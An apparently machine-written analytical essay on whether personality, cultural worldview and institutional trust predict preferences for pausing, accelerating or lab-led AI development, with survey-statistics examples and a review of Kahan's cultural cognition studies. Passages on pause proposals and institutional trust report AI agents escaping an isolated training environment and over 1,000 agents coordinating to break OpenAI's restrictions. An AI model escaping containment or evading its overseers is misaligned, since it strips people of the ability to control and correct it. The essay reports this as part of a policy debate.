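# Temperament, risk perception and cultural worldview as drivers of AI strategy preferences

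## Three kinds of plan, and the traits that might explain who favors them

People who follow advanced AI closely disagree about what to do with it. Some want governments or companies to halt development of the most capable systems, or at least slow it sharply. Others want development to go as fast as possible. A third group would leave the work, and most of the responsibility for making it safe, to the leading AI companies, usually called labs. A person's choice among these plans is their strategy preference. People may disagree because they expect different things to happen. Another possible explanation is that they differ in how much they worry, how willing they are to gamble, and how much they trust companies or governments, and would still disagree even if they shared every forecast.

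Two people could both expect AI to outperform humans at nearly everything by 2032, and both put the chance that it then kills everyone at 15 percent. One might still want a pause while the other wants a careful lab to keep going and get there first. Because their forecasts are the same, we can't use them to predict which plan each person favors.

A similar pair appeared in public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of making AI behave as intended), replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's own estimate was ">10% within the next decade",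 in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hubinger kept his job. Coxon left the industry and called for a coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving what models can do, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

The match is loose. Coxon's warning covered the rest of the 2020s and Hubinger's estimate the next ten years, and working at a lab is not the same as thinking that labs should be in charge. The bigger problem is that even if the dates and probabilities matched perfectly, other beliefs could differ. In Coxon's view, Anthropic's staff carry on because they think no rival would act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely (Fortune, 2026). Two people with identical temperaments could disagree about whether that is true and so favor opposite plans. The pair is a good reason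 to measure people's traits, but it is not yet evidence that traits explain why people favor different plans.

### Pause, acceleration and lab-led plans

A pause is a deliberate halt or marked slowing of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day. It can be voluntary or enforced. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a strict version on September 3, 2026. Their bill, as summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development generally until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Other proposals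 are milder. A July 2026 essay previewed in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a "verified slowdown" between the US and China, which would stretch the approach to superintelligence over a decade or so instead of a single year. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by one lab acting alone. The lab would move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed.

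Acceleration means developing AI as fast as possible with few restrictions made in advance. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for it on the grounds that people alive today stand to gain from faster medical progress and greater prosperity. Barnett thinks human extinction from AI is very unlikely, doubts that delay would make it much less likely, and argues that technologies mostly become safe through wide use, as planes and elevators did. Barnett would still accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. With eight billion people alive, ten points of risk come to 800 million expected deaths, and one point to 80 million. Barnett estimates that during a decade's delay nearly a billion people would die whom faster medicine might have saved. A different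 estimate of how much each year of delay reduces the risk could therefore reverse the preference without any change in temperament.

Some people favor pushing ahead even though they don't think the danger is low. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) accepts a "moderate existential risk" and holds that never building superintelligence would be worse. wolajacy also makes an empirical argument that a pause would probably turn into a long slump from which the field would struggle to restart, because investment momentum drives much of current progress and investors scare easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing the risk of extinction, has also come out for pushing ahead. Haggstrom, who was shocked by this, reports that Bostrom still thinks premature superintelligence could well kill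 everyone.

In a lab-led plan, the leading AI companies keep developing AI and carry the main responsibility for safety. The usual rationale, which Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, is that somebody will build the technology, so it should be the most careful developer. Coxon objects that private companies should not be making this decision alone, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A current example of a lab-led plan is the proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published on November 30, 2026. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how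 much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would sit, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

OpenAI's proposal combines a lab-led plan with a pause. The labs would reach the agreement among themselves, but a lab that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the threshold. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it has already halted once, in September, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its isolated training environment. Yet Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they justify both building and setting limits with the same belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control.

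Mixtures like this were common by late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Two months earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They asked for the means to slow down, which is less than asking for a slowdown. If a pollster asked only whether AI development should go slower, Sanders, Coxon and Amodei might all say yes, but they disagree about who should decide and whether anyone can force a lab to comply.

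### Beliefs and traits

Stated empirical beliefs are what a person says is likely to happen, such as when powerful AI will arrive and how probable a catastrophe is. Hubinger's ">10%" is one example. People in AI circles call such a figure "p(doom)", but they differ on what counts as doom, what period the figure covers, and whether it assumes that someone builds superhuman AI. A person's stated belief may also differ from the one they act on, since they can repeat a number they picked up from friends but act on a hunch they never put into numbers.

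Temperament is a person's lasting tendencies of feeling and reaction, such as proneness to worry or readiness to take risks. A personality trait is a broader thing: any lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, temperament included. Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five, which are five scales on which everyone has a position:

- Openness to experience: curiosity, imagination, a taste for new ideas.
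- Conscientiousness: orderliness, self-discipline, reliability.
- Extraversion: sociability, energy, enjoyment of excitement.
- Agreeableness: warmth, cooperativeness, readiness to think well of others.
- Neuroticism: how easily and how often a person feels anxious, sad or angry. (Some researchers score it in reverse and call it emotional stability.)

It's easy to invent a reason why any of these traits would lead someone to favor a particular plan, so such explanations deserve distrust. Anxious people might want a pause because they fear catastrophe, or acceleration because they fear dying of something that AI might have cured. People high in openness might welcome new technology, or they might be more willing to take a strange argument about its dangers seriously. We need data to tell which explanation is right, if either is.

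Psychologists call a trait stable when people keep roughly the same order on it over the years. Someone more anxious than most at 30 is probably still more anxious than most at 45, even if the whole group has become less anxious. A stable trait can still change, and it need not be inborn. Stable traits are useful for explaining views on AI because a trait that a person had before ever hearing of superintelligence can't be a product of their opinion about it, though upbringing, say, could have shaped both. But if a researcher asks people about AI and, five minutes later, whether new technology makes them uneasy, their opinion about AI could influence the second answer.

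A cultural worldview is a person's lasting view of how society should be ordered. Researchers usually score it on two scales, one running from individualism to a more communal outlook and the other from egalitarianism to hierarchy. Unlike temperament, it is a view about who should have power and who owes what to whom, so a calm person and a nervous one can share it. It also differs from party loyalty. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing nationalist, have joined forces against data centers. According to the thesis of cultural cognition, people form factual beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups, so worldview might affect which plan they prefer by shaping those beliefs.

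Institutional trust is willingness to rely on a body, such as a government or a company, to act competently and in good faith. It is the least trait-like of the terms defined here, because it can and should respond to news. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in its announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A person might reasonably trust OpenAI less after reading that, but their neuroticism score would stay about the same. Some people trust institutions in general more than others do, and that difference may be lasting, but a survey question about one company in one month measures both general trust and reactions to recent news.

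### Using AI, regulating it and choosing a plan

Most research on personality and AI measures whether people like to use AI or want it regulated, not which plans they favor. Readers, and sometimes researchers, treat the results as if they were about strategy. But liking to use AI, wanting it regulated and favoring a particular strategy are separate outcomes, and a person's answer on one is a poor predictor of their answers on the others.

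Liking AI products is different from supporting further AI development. Someone can rely on a chatbot all day and still think that the next few generations of models should wait. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* build these systems for a living, so a dislike of the technology would be an odd explanation for their worry. A person who finds chatbots irritating and useless, meanwhile, may see no reason to halt anything. If a study found that anxious people use AI less, that would be evidence about how people choose software, and it would take further evidence to show that anxious people favor a pause.

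Support for regulating AI is a better guide to which plan someone favors, but it doesn't separate the plans very well. A supporter of the Sanders and Casar bill would agree that governments should regulate AI. So might someone who wants labs to keep building under outside inspection, or an accelerationist thinking of a law against deepfake fraud. A question that asks only whether people want more or less regulation groups all three together.

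To measure a preference among plans, a researcher has to make people choose between them, preferably in a way that requires giving something up. A survey could use Barnett's two trades, asking whether people would accept a one-year delay in new medicines to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and whether they would accept a ten-year delay to cut it by one. It would also help to ask who should have the power to impose the delay, since a lab-led slowdown and an enforced pause differ on this.

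### The weak claim and the strong claim

Suppose someone has to guess which plan a stranger favors and can see only one of two sets of information. The first is the stranger's scores on personality, worldview and trust. The second is the stranger's stated estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is.

The weak claim is that traits predict strategy preferences at all, so that knowing people's trait scores helps you guess which plan they favor. This is easy to satisfy, because in a survey of several thousand people, a correlation far too weak to notice in daily life can still be statistically significant. The important questions are how large the correlation is and whether it involves views on AI plans or only on chatbots.

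The strong claim is that traits predict strategy preferences better than stated beliefs do. Testing it requires a study that measures traits, beliefs and preferences among plans in the same people, and few studies do. Traits and beliefs are also not independent. An anxious person may give a higher p(doom) because of the anxiety, in which case the trait affects preferences indirectly, through the belief, in addition to any direct effect.

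The answer depends heavily on which beliefs the researcher puts in the envelope. If it contains only a date and a probability, it omits the question that decides the matter for Barnett (how much would a year of delay improve safety?) and the one that Coxon says keeps Anthropic's staff at work (would a rival be less careful?). Traits could then seem to explain a lot only because nobody asked about the beliefs that mattered. The answer may also vary with who the stranger is. Someone who has never thought about when powerful AI will arrive will give a date if a pollster insists, but it would be surprising if that date influenced much else in their thinking. Forecasts could plausibly matter more for someone who has spent years on the question, as Coxon and Hubinger have, or that person's colleagues could all share the same forecasts, which then wouldn't explain their disagreements.

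## What it means for a trait to predict a preference better than a belief does

Suppose researchers ask several thousand people how prone they are to worry (the trait), how likely they think an AI catastrophe is (the belief), and how strongly they favor a pause (the preference). The results below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that high scores on one tend to go with neither high nor low scores on the other. In this survey, support for a pause correlates 0.40 with worry and 0.58 with belief, measured as p(doom). If the scores follow bell curves and you pick two people at random, the one who worries more will also be the one keener on a pause about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The one with the higher p(doom) will be keener on a pause about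 70 percent of the time.

Worry and belief also correlate with each other, at 0.40, so belief might explain some of the link between worry and support for a pause. A standardized regression coefficient accounts for this by comparing people who differ on one predictor but match on the other. It measures differences in standard deviations, and a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The coefficients are 0.20 for worry and 0.50 for belief. So if two people give the same p(doom) and one is a standard deviation more prone to worry, we'd expect that person to support a pause more strongly, by 0.20 standard deviations.

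Researchers also report the share of variance explained. The variance is the average squared error you get if you guess that everyone's support for a pause is exactly average. Using people's worry scores to make better guesses reduces that error by 16 percent, which is the square of the correlation. Using belief alone reduces it by 34 percent, and using both reduces it by 37 percent. The added variance explained is what one predictor contributes when you already have the other. Worry adds about 3 percentage points to what belief explains, and belief adds 21 to what worry explains. Either predictor could supply the remaining 13 points, and no calculation can determine which one is responsible for them.

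Belief predicts better than worry on all of these measures, so the strong claim fails in this survey. But "explained" here only means "helped to predict". The results don't show whether worry or belief makes people want a pause, because they are consistent with more than one answer.

### Three causal pictures

A trait may affect a preference by shaping a belief. In that case, anxious people want a pause because they expect a catastrophe, and they would lose interest in a pause if someone convinced them that the danger was small. Alternatively, the trait may affect the preference directly, so that anxious people want a pause more than calm people do, even when both give the same p(doom).

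The two can operate together. If each standard deviation of worry raises belief by 0.4 and directly raises support for a pause by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support by 0.5, the result would be exactly the survey results above. *Testing Mediation with Regression Analysis* (Newsom, 2025) defines an indirect effect as the part that runs through an intervening variable, or "mediator". Here the mediator is belief, so worry's indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Adding the direct effect of 0.20 gives a total effect of 0.40, half of it through belief. Belief's correlation with support (0.58) is larger than its effect (0.50) because worry raises both, which adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

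This makes "better" ambiguous. Beliefs are the first thing to ask about when predicting strangers' preferences. But worry may still be an important source of those preferences even though it adds only 3 points, because that figure leaves out worry's effect through beliefs.

The remaining possibility is that the preference comes first and people report beliefs that fit it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay looked for this in climate opinion, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). Participants read that temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans said they believed warming would be at least that large, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the remedy. In a separate experiment,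 people with liberal views on gun control played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay's samples were small, between 120 and 188 people. Well-known results about climate persuasion have also replicated unevenly. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, found limited evidence for three highly cited strategies in five replications. This doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, but it is a reason not to rely on their exact percentages. The effect they describe could plausibly occur with AI too. A person who hates the idea of a ban with prison terms may find reasons to give a low p(doom), and a person who already wants the labs shut may find reasons to give a high one.

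### Why a one-time survey can't choose between them

The invented survey would produce the same data if preference affected belief instead of the reverse. Suppose worry raises support for a pause by 0.4, support for a pause raises the stated p(doom) by 0.5, and worry also raises p(doom) directly by 0.2. The correlations are still 0.40 between worry and belief, 0.40 between worry and preference, and 0.58 between belief and preference. The regression coefficients and the 37 percent don't change either. But in this version belief has no effect on preference, so persuading people to lower their p(doom) wouldn't change their support for a pause. The path sizes match those in the original version only because of the round numbers. With other correlations, the reversed paths would differ in size but fit the data equally well, so even surveying a million people wouldn't show which version is right.

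*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the US to test perceived risk and trust as predictors of support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. These outcomes are closer to a preference for a pause than answers to a general question about regulation. But the study's model assumes that perceived risk influences policy support, and a single round of answers can't test that assumption.

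### Designs that could

A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, can at least show which change came first. Suppose people whose p(doom) rose in spring had moved toward a pause by autumn, while people who warmed to a pause in spring had not raised their p(doom) by autumn. The preference-first account would then be much less plausible. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* likewise requires the cause to come before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome. For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 US adults the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The totals show how overall opinion changed. To test causal order, a researcher would need to link each person's answers across waves, and even then a news story could have changed beliefs quickly and preferences slowly, with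 neither causing the other.

Randomized information gives stronger evidence because chance decides who receives it. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave some of 2,440 US adults a date for AI-driven job losses (2026, 2030 or 2060) and compared them with a control group. According to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally didn't raise concern. The treatments combined did raise concern, but they didn't change support for a basic income, limits on automation or job retraining.

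Beliefs may drive policy preferences even when an experiment that changes beliefs finds no change in preferences, because the change in belief may have been too small to produce a detectable effect. If information shifts belief by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief shifts preference by 0.5, then preference shifts by 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that.

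Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that political statements about AI and automation changed policy preferences among 11,418 respondents in the US, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted policy intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But each statement contained a forecast followed by a promise of matching policies, so readers could have taken up the policy without changing what they expected to happen. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, randomizes videos and information and measures both economic expectations and support for AI regulation, so it can check whether the two move together. Even if they do, that would not show that expectations changed support, because a video might frighten people and the fear might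 change both answers. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) argues more generally that even experiments do not remove every threat to inferences about mediators.

Researchers can also survey the same people before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. Their average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. Temperament doesn't change in an hour, so a stable trait can't by itself explain a shift within the same person, though it could affect who shifts. But the study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.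 The priority question also doesn't show which plan someone prefers, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement it quotes.

All these designs test the link between belief and preference. Nobody can randomly assign a temperament, so evidence about traits will stay weaker. The best substitute is probably a personality score recorded years before the person had any opinion about AI.

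### Noise in the measure of belief

Suppose the invented survey's question about p(doom) is a poor measure of belief, while the trait and belief still affect preference as originally described. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's answers that reflects real differences between them, and the rest is noise. At a reliability of 0.5, belief's correlation with preference drops from 0.58 to 0.41, and its coefficient from 0.50 to 0.32. The coefficient for worry, the trait, rises from 0.20 to 0.31. The two coefficients are now almost equal, though nothing about the people has changed. The regression can't fully adjust for a belief measured this poorly, so some of belief's influence shows up in the coefficient for worry.

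The estimated indirect effect falls too, from 0.20 to 0.09, which fits the warning by Hayes and Lunney, in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*, that noise in a mediator typically pulls this estimate toward zero. Noise in the trait measure works the other way, so what matters is which of the two the researcher measured worse:

| Reliability of trait measure | Reliability of belief measure | Trait coefficient | Belief coefficient |
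|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

A reliability of 0.8 for the trait and 0.4 for the belief is the realistic combination to worry about. Psychologists usually measure a trait by averaging answers to several questions, which cancels out some of the noise, while surveys often measure a belief with a single question. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) puts the typical reliability of a single item at about 0.4 and that of an acceptable multi-item scale at about 0.8.

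They illustrate this with ice cream sales, which rise on the same days as swimming pool deaths because both increase in hot weather. The link disappears after controlling for the recorded temperature. But when the control is people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, ice cream sales still "predict" the deaths in 92 percent of simulations. Larger samples make this error more likely because the regression has more power to detect the remaining link. In one of their scenarios, with 30,000 people and modest correlations, a predictor that contributes nothing of its own passes the significance test 76 percent of the time. So a big survey that finds a "unique" effect of temperament after controlling for one question about risk provides very little evidence that temperament matters independently of beliefs about risk.

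There is direct evidence that p(doom) estimates are noisy. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in a poll of about 500 Americans, 35 percent changed their estimate within minutes, after reading a short argument, with 20 percent raising it and 15 percent lowering it. An argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which has no bearing on extinction, performed much like the real ones. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider or text box. The poll was informal and doesn't yield a reliability figure, but its results suggest that reliability isn't high.

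Measuring belief with several questions would help. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error and the paths between variables together. Researchers have already used these models to study attitudes toward AI.

### A belief measure that leaves out most of the belief

Averaging ten answers about p(doom) would remove much of the noise, but it wouldn't separate the beliefs behind them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that each estimate combines a person's views on timelines, the difficulty of alignment, the competence of governance and the ways things might fail. Two people might both say 15 percent, one because they think alignment is very hard but governments are capable, and the other because they think alignment is fairly easy but governments are hopeless. An enforced pause would make much more sense to the first person than to the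 second, even if both are equally anxious.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent while their companies kept building. From the figures alone, an analyst can't tell whether this reflects an appetite for risk or a belief that rivals would build the same thing less carefully. Other surveys collect even less information. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has respondents rate AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), so someone afraid of unemployment and someone afraid of extinction could both answer 6.

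Omitting relevant beliefs from a regression can distort the results in the same way as measurement noise. If p(doom) captures only half the variance in the expectations that matter, and the trait is also related to the rest, the trait's coefficient will partly reflect beliefs the survey didn't measure.

### Trait scales that restate the preference

Trait measures can also exaggerate how well traits predict preferences, because a scale may include a question that nearly restates the preference. For example, a five-question scale of unease about technology might have four questions about gadgets that are unrelated to views on AI strategy. The fifth might ask whether companies release powerful technology too fast, and correlate 0.8 with support for a pause because it's almost the same question. If the four gadget questions correlate 0.3 with one another and not at all with the fifth, the whole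 scale will correlate 0.27 with support for a pause. A researcher could publish that correlation as the effect of a personality trait, even though it comes entirely from the fifth question.

Predictors in real studies can overlap with the outcome in this way. One predictor in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* is trust in AI companies to regulate and control AI, and someone who lacks that trust has already partly answered whether the companies should slow down. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), ideology influences support for legal rules largely through whether people think existing policy is adequate. That finding is useful, but thinking current rules are inadequate is nearly the same opinion as thinking there should be more rules.

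One check is to drop the questions that resemble the outcome and see whether the correlation remains. This works less well for worldviews. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3* treats the questions on its scales as indicators of an unobservable disposition, so in principle researchers could swap some of them for others. But a scale of individualism has to include questions about government interference, and an enforced AI pause is government interference. If researchers removed every question that resembles the outcome, the scale might no longer measure individualism.

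## Cultural worldviews and how they shape beliefs about risk

*Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (2006) points out that Americans' answers to three separate factual questions tend to go together: whether private guns make a country safer, whether the climate is dangerously warming, and whether abortion harms women's health. This would be strange if people disagreed only because some had seen more of the evidence than others. The cultural theory of risk offers another explanation, that people pick out the dangers that fit their view of how society should work. Of the traits that might explain who favors which AI plan, cultural worldview comes with the most detailed account of how it shapes people's beliefs.

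### Grid and group

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the theory in *Risk and Culture* (1982). It uses two dimensions that Douglas had developed earlier. "Group" is how much people's lives depend on a collective. Where group is weak, people compete and fend for themselves. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, age or family background decides what a person may do. An army is high on both, and a street market is low on both. Combining the two gives four ways of life, each with its own worldview:

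- **Individualism** (weak group, low grid). Individualists like commerce and industry, and they tend to dismiss claims of environmental danger because accepting them would justify restrictions.
- **Egalitarianism** (strong group, low grid). Egalitarians see commerce and industry as sources of inequality and selfishness, so they readily believe that those activities are also dangerous.
- **Hierarchy** (strong group, high grid). Hierarchists hear a warning about technology as an accusation against the people in charge. They worry more about crime, deviance and disorder.
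- **Fatalism** (weak group, high grid). Fatalists feel that other people or luck control their lives, and they see little point in precautions.

For Douglas and Wildavsky, an argument about nuclear power is partly about who deserves blame and who should have authority. People can have that argument whether the danger is real or imaginary.

### From theory to questionnaire

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made the first survey scales for cultural worldviews around 1990, using questions from two polls of San Francisco and Oakland residents. His hierarchy scale included "I think I am stricter about right and wrong than most people". A fatalism scale, added later, included "Cooperating with others rarely works". The egalitarianism scale included a statement that the misuse of scientific and expert knowledge is a very serious problem, which comes close to restating the perceptions of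 risk that the scale was used to predict.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, describes two other problems with Dake's scales in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. People's answers within each scale were often inconsistent with one another. And because each worldview had its own scale, someone could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory makes no prediction about them.

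Kahan's group therefore uses two scales, which together place each person at a single point on a map. One runs from individualism to communitarianism (their name for strong group) and includes the item "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". The other runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and includes "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". The short versions have six items each, three leaning toward each end of the scale, and have respectable reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.84 in the US.

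The new scales also changed the theory. In Kahan's scheme, a person who combines weak group with high grid is a "hierarchical individualist", such as a rancher who resents outside interference but runs the ranch by strict rank. Douglas would have expected that person to be a fatalist. Kahan admits to never having understood how fatalism could be a group's way of life, and leaves it out. Most technology studies by Kahan's research group compare hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, because the theory predicts the two will disagree most.

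### How loyalty to a group becomes a belief about facts

Douglas and Wildavsky thought people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Critics objected that this treats a way of life as if it could arrange its own survival. Cultural cognition theory instead explains these beliefs through a series of ordinary psychological steps.

Cultural worldviews shape beliefs about risk partly through group identity. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine a worker at an Oklahoma City oil refinery who starts voicing anxiety about climate change. The worker's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, but they could lose friends over it. Each person therefore has a reason to believe what their peers believe, even if everyone ends up worse off when the whole country does this. Kahan calls the tendency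 to adopt peers' beliefs identity-protective cognition and thinks it operates unconsciously.

People find it easier to believe that behavior they admire is safe and behavior they despise is dangerous. A quick good or bad feeling about a hazard can settle their judgment before they have seen any evidence. They then look for evidence that supports the judgment, remember it better, and find fault with evidence against it.

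Worldview also affects whom people regard as an expert. Kahan and colleagues showed people the résumé of an invented scientist with a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants then read an excerpt in which the scientist called underground storage of nuclear waste either safe or unsafe. Other versions covered climate change and concealed handguns. Participants were far more likely to call the scientist a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert" when the conclusion suited their worldview. Someone who judges experts this way for years will come to think that most scientists agree with them. Consistent with this, a national survey by the same researchers found that hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed about what most experts believe.

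An experiment with 1,500 Americans tested how arguments and the experts making them affect beliefs about the safety of the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Arguments for and against the vaccine widened the gap between cultural groups. The gap grew further when each argument came from an invented expert whose values readers would expect to match it. When the experts swapped sides, the gap shrank, and individualists and communitarians even reversed positions relative to each other.

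The person ends up with a factual belief that they hold sincerely and can defend by citing evidence and experts.

### The white male effect

In US surveys, white men rate most hazards as smaller than women and minorities do. Earlier researchers traced much of this difference to about a third of white men, who seemed to find almost nothing risky. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested whether worldview could explain the difference in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005). They surveyed 1,844 US adults by phone in 2004 and averaged each person's concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. The figures here come from the 2005 draft. The final version is *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007).

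Forty-nine percent of white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 8 percent of black men. White men with that worldview averaged 2.61 on environmental concern. White men who were egalitarian communitarians averaged 3.23, close to the white women (3.35), black men (3.38) and black women (3.34) who shared their worldview, and the remaining differences weren't statistically significant. Once the researchers accounted for worldview, the racial difference in the whole sample disappeared. The sex difference came mostly from hierarchical men, who were much less worried than hierarchical women. The researchers argue that accusations against industry threaten these men more because they get their standing from running businesses and government.

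The survey also included two questions about thrill-seeking, an aspect of temperament. Thrill-seeking had a standardized coefficient of −0.02 with environmental concern, compared with −0.27 for hierarchy and −0.09 for individualism. Two questions are a limited measure, and liking thrills isn't the opposite of being prone to worry, but worldview clearly predicted environmental concern better in this survey.

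The survey can't establish why worldview and concern go together. The researchers attributed the pattern to anxiety about status in the 2005 draft and to the protection of identity in the published article. The same data fit both explanations, which are closely related.

### Nanotechnology

Climate change and guns were already politically divisive when Kahan's group studied them. To test whether worldview shapes opinion from the start, the group needed a technology that few people had heard of, and it chose nanotechnology. This makes the nanotechnology experiment the closest model for AI.

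*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports an online survey of about 1,850 Americans from December 2006. Over 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a brief definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one on possible dangers, such as harmful particles in the lungs and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated whether the benefits would outweigh the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores being more favorable.

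Reading two balanced paragraphs of information had almost no effect on the average rating, which was 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them. But it divided people with opposite worldviews, who gave similar ratings when they knew almost nothing. Hierarchical individualists who read the paragraphs were more favorable than those who didn't (2.81 against 2.65), and egalitarian communitarians who read them were less favorable (2.57 against 2.73).

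Kahan's later chapter presents this much more dramatically. Without information, 61 percent of each group think the benefits outweigh the risks, and with it, 86 percent of hierarchical individualists and 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians do. Those percentages are estimates from a regression model, and each group's average rating shifted by only 0.16 points. The group that read the information was also fairly small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to get a significant result. There is reasonable evidence that a divide opened up, but only weak evidence that it was huge.

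*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) also tested the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that people come to like a technology as they learn about it. Among people who had read only a definition of nanotechnology, 81 percent of those already familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, genetically modified food and guns, and reading about nanotechnology can't have caused that. A better explanation is that individualists were both more interested in new technology and less afraid of it. It could be the same mistake to infer that the public will come to like AI through exposure because heavy users like it.

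The parallel with AI isn't exact, because many people have used a chatbot and formed opinions about it, whereas the public had no comparable experience of nanotechnology in 2006. The experiment is probably a better guide to opinion on superintelligence or a halt to training, which most people have thought about much less. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) has since applied Kahan's two dimensions to AI.

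### Climate change and science literacy

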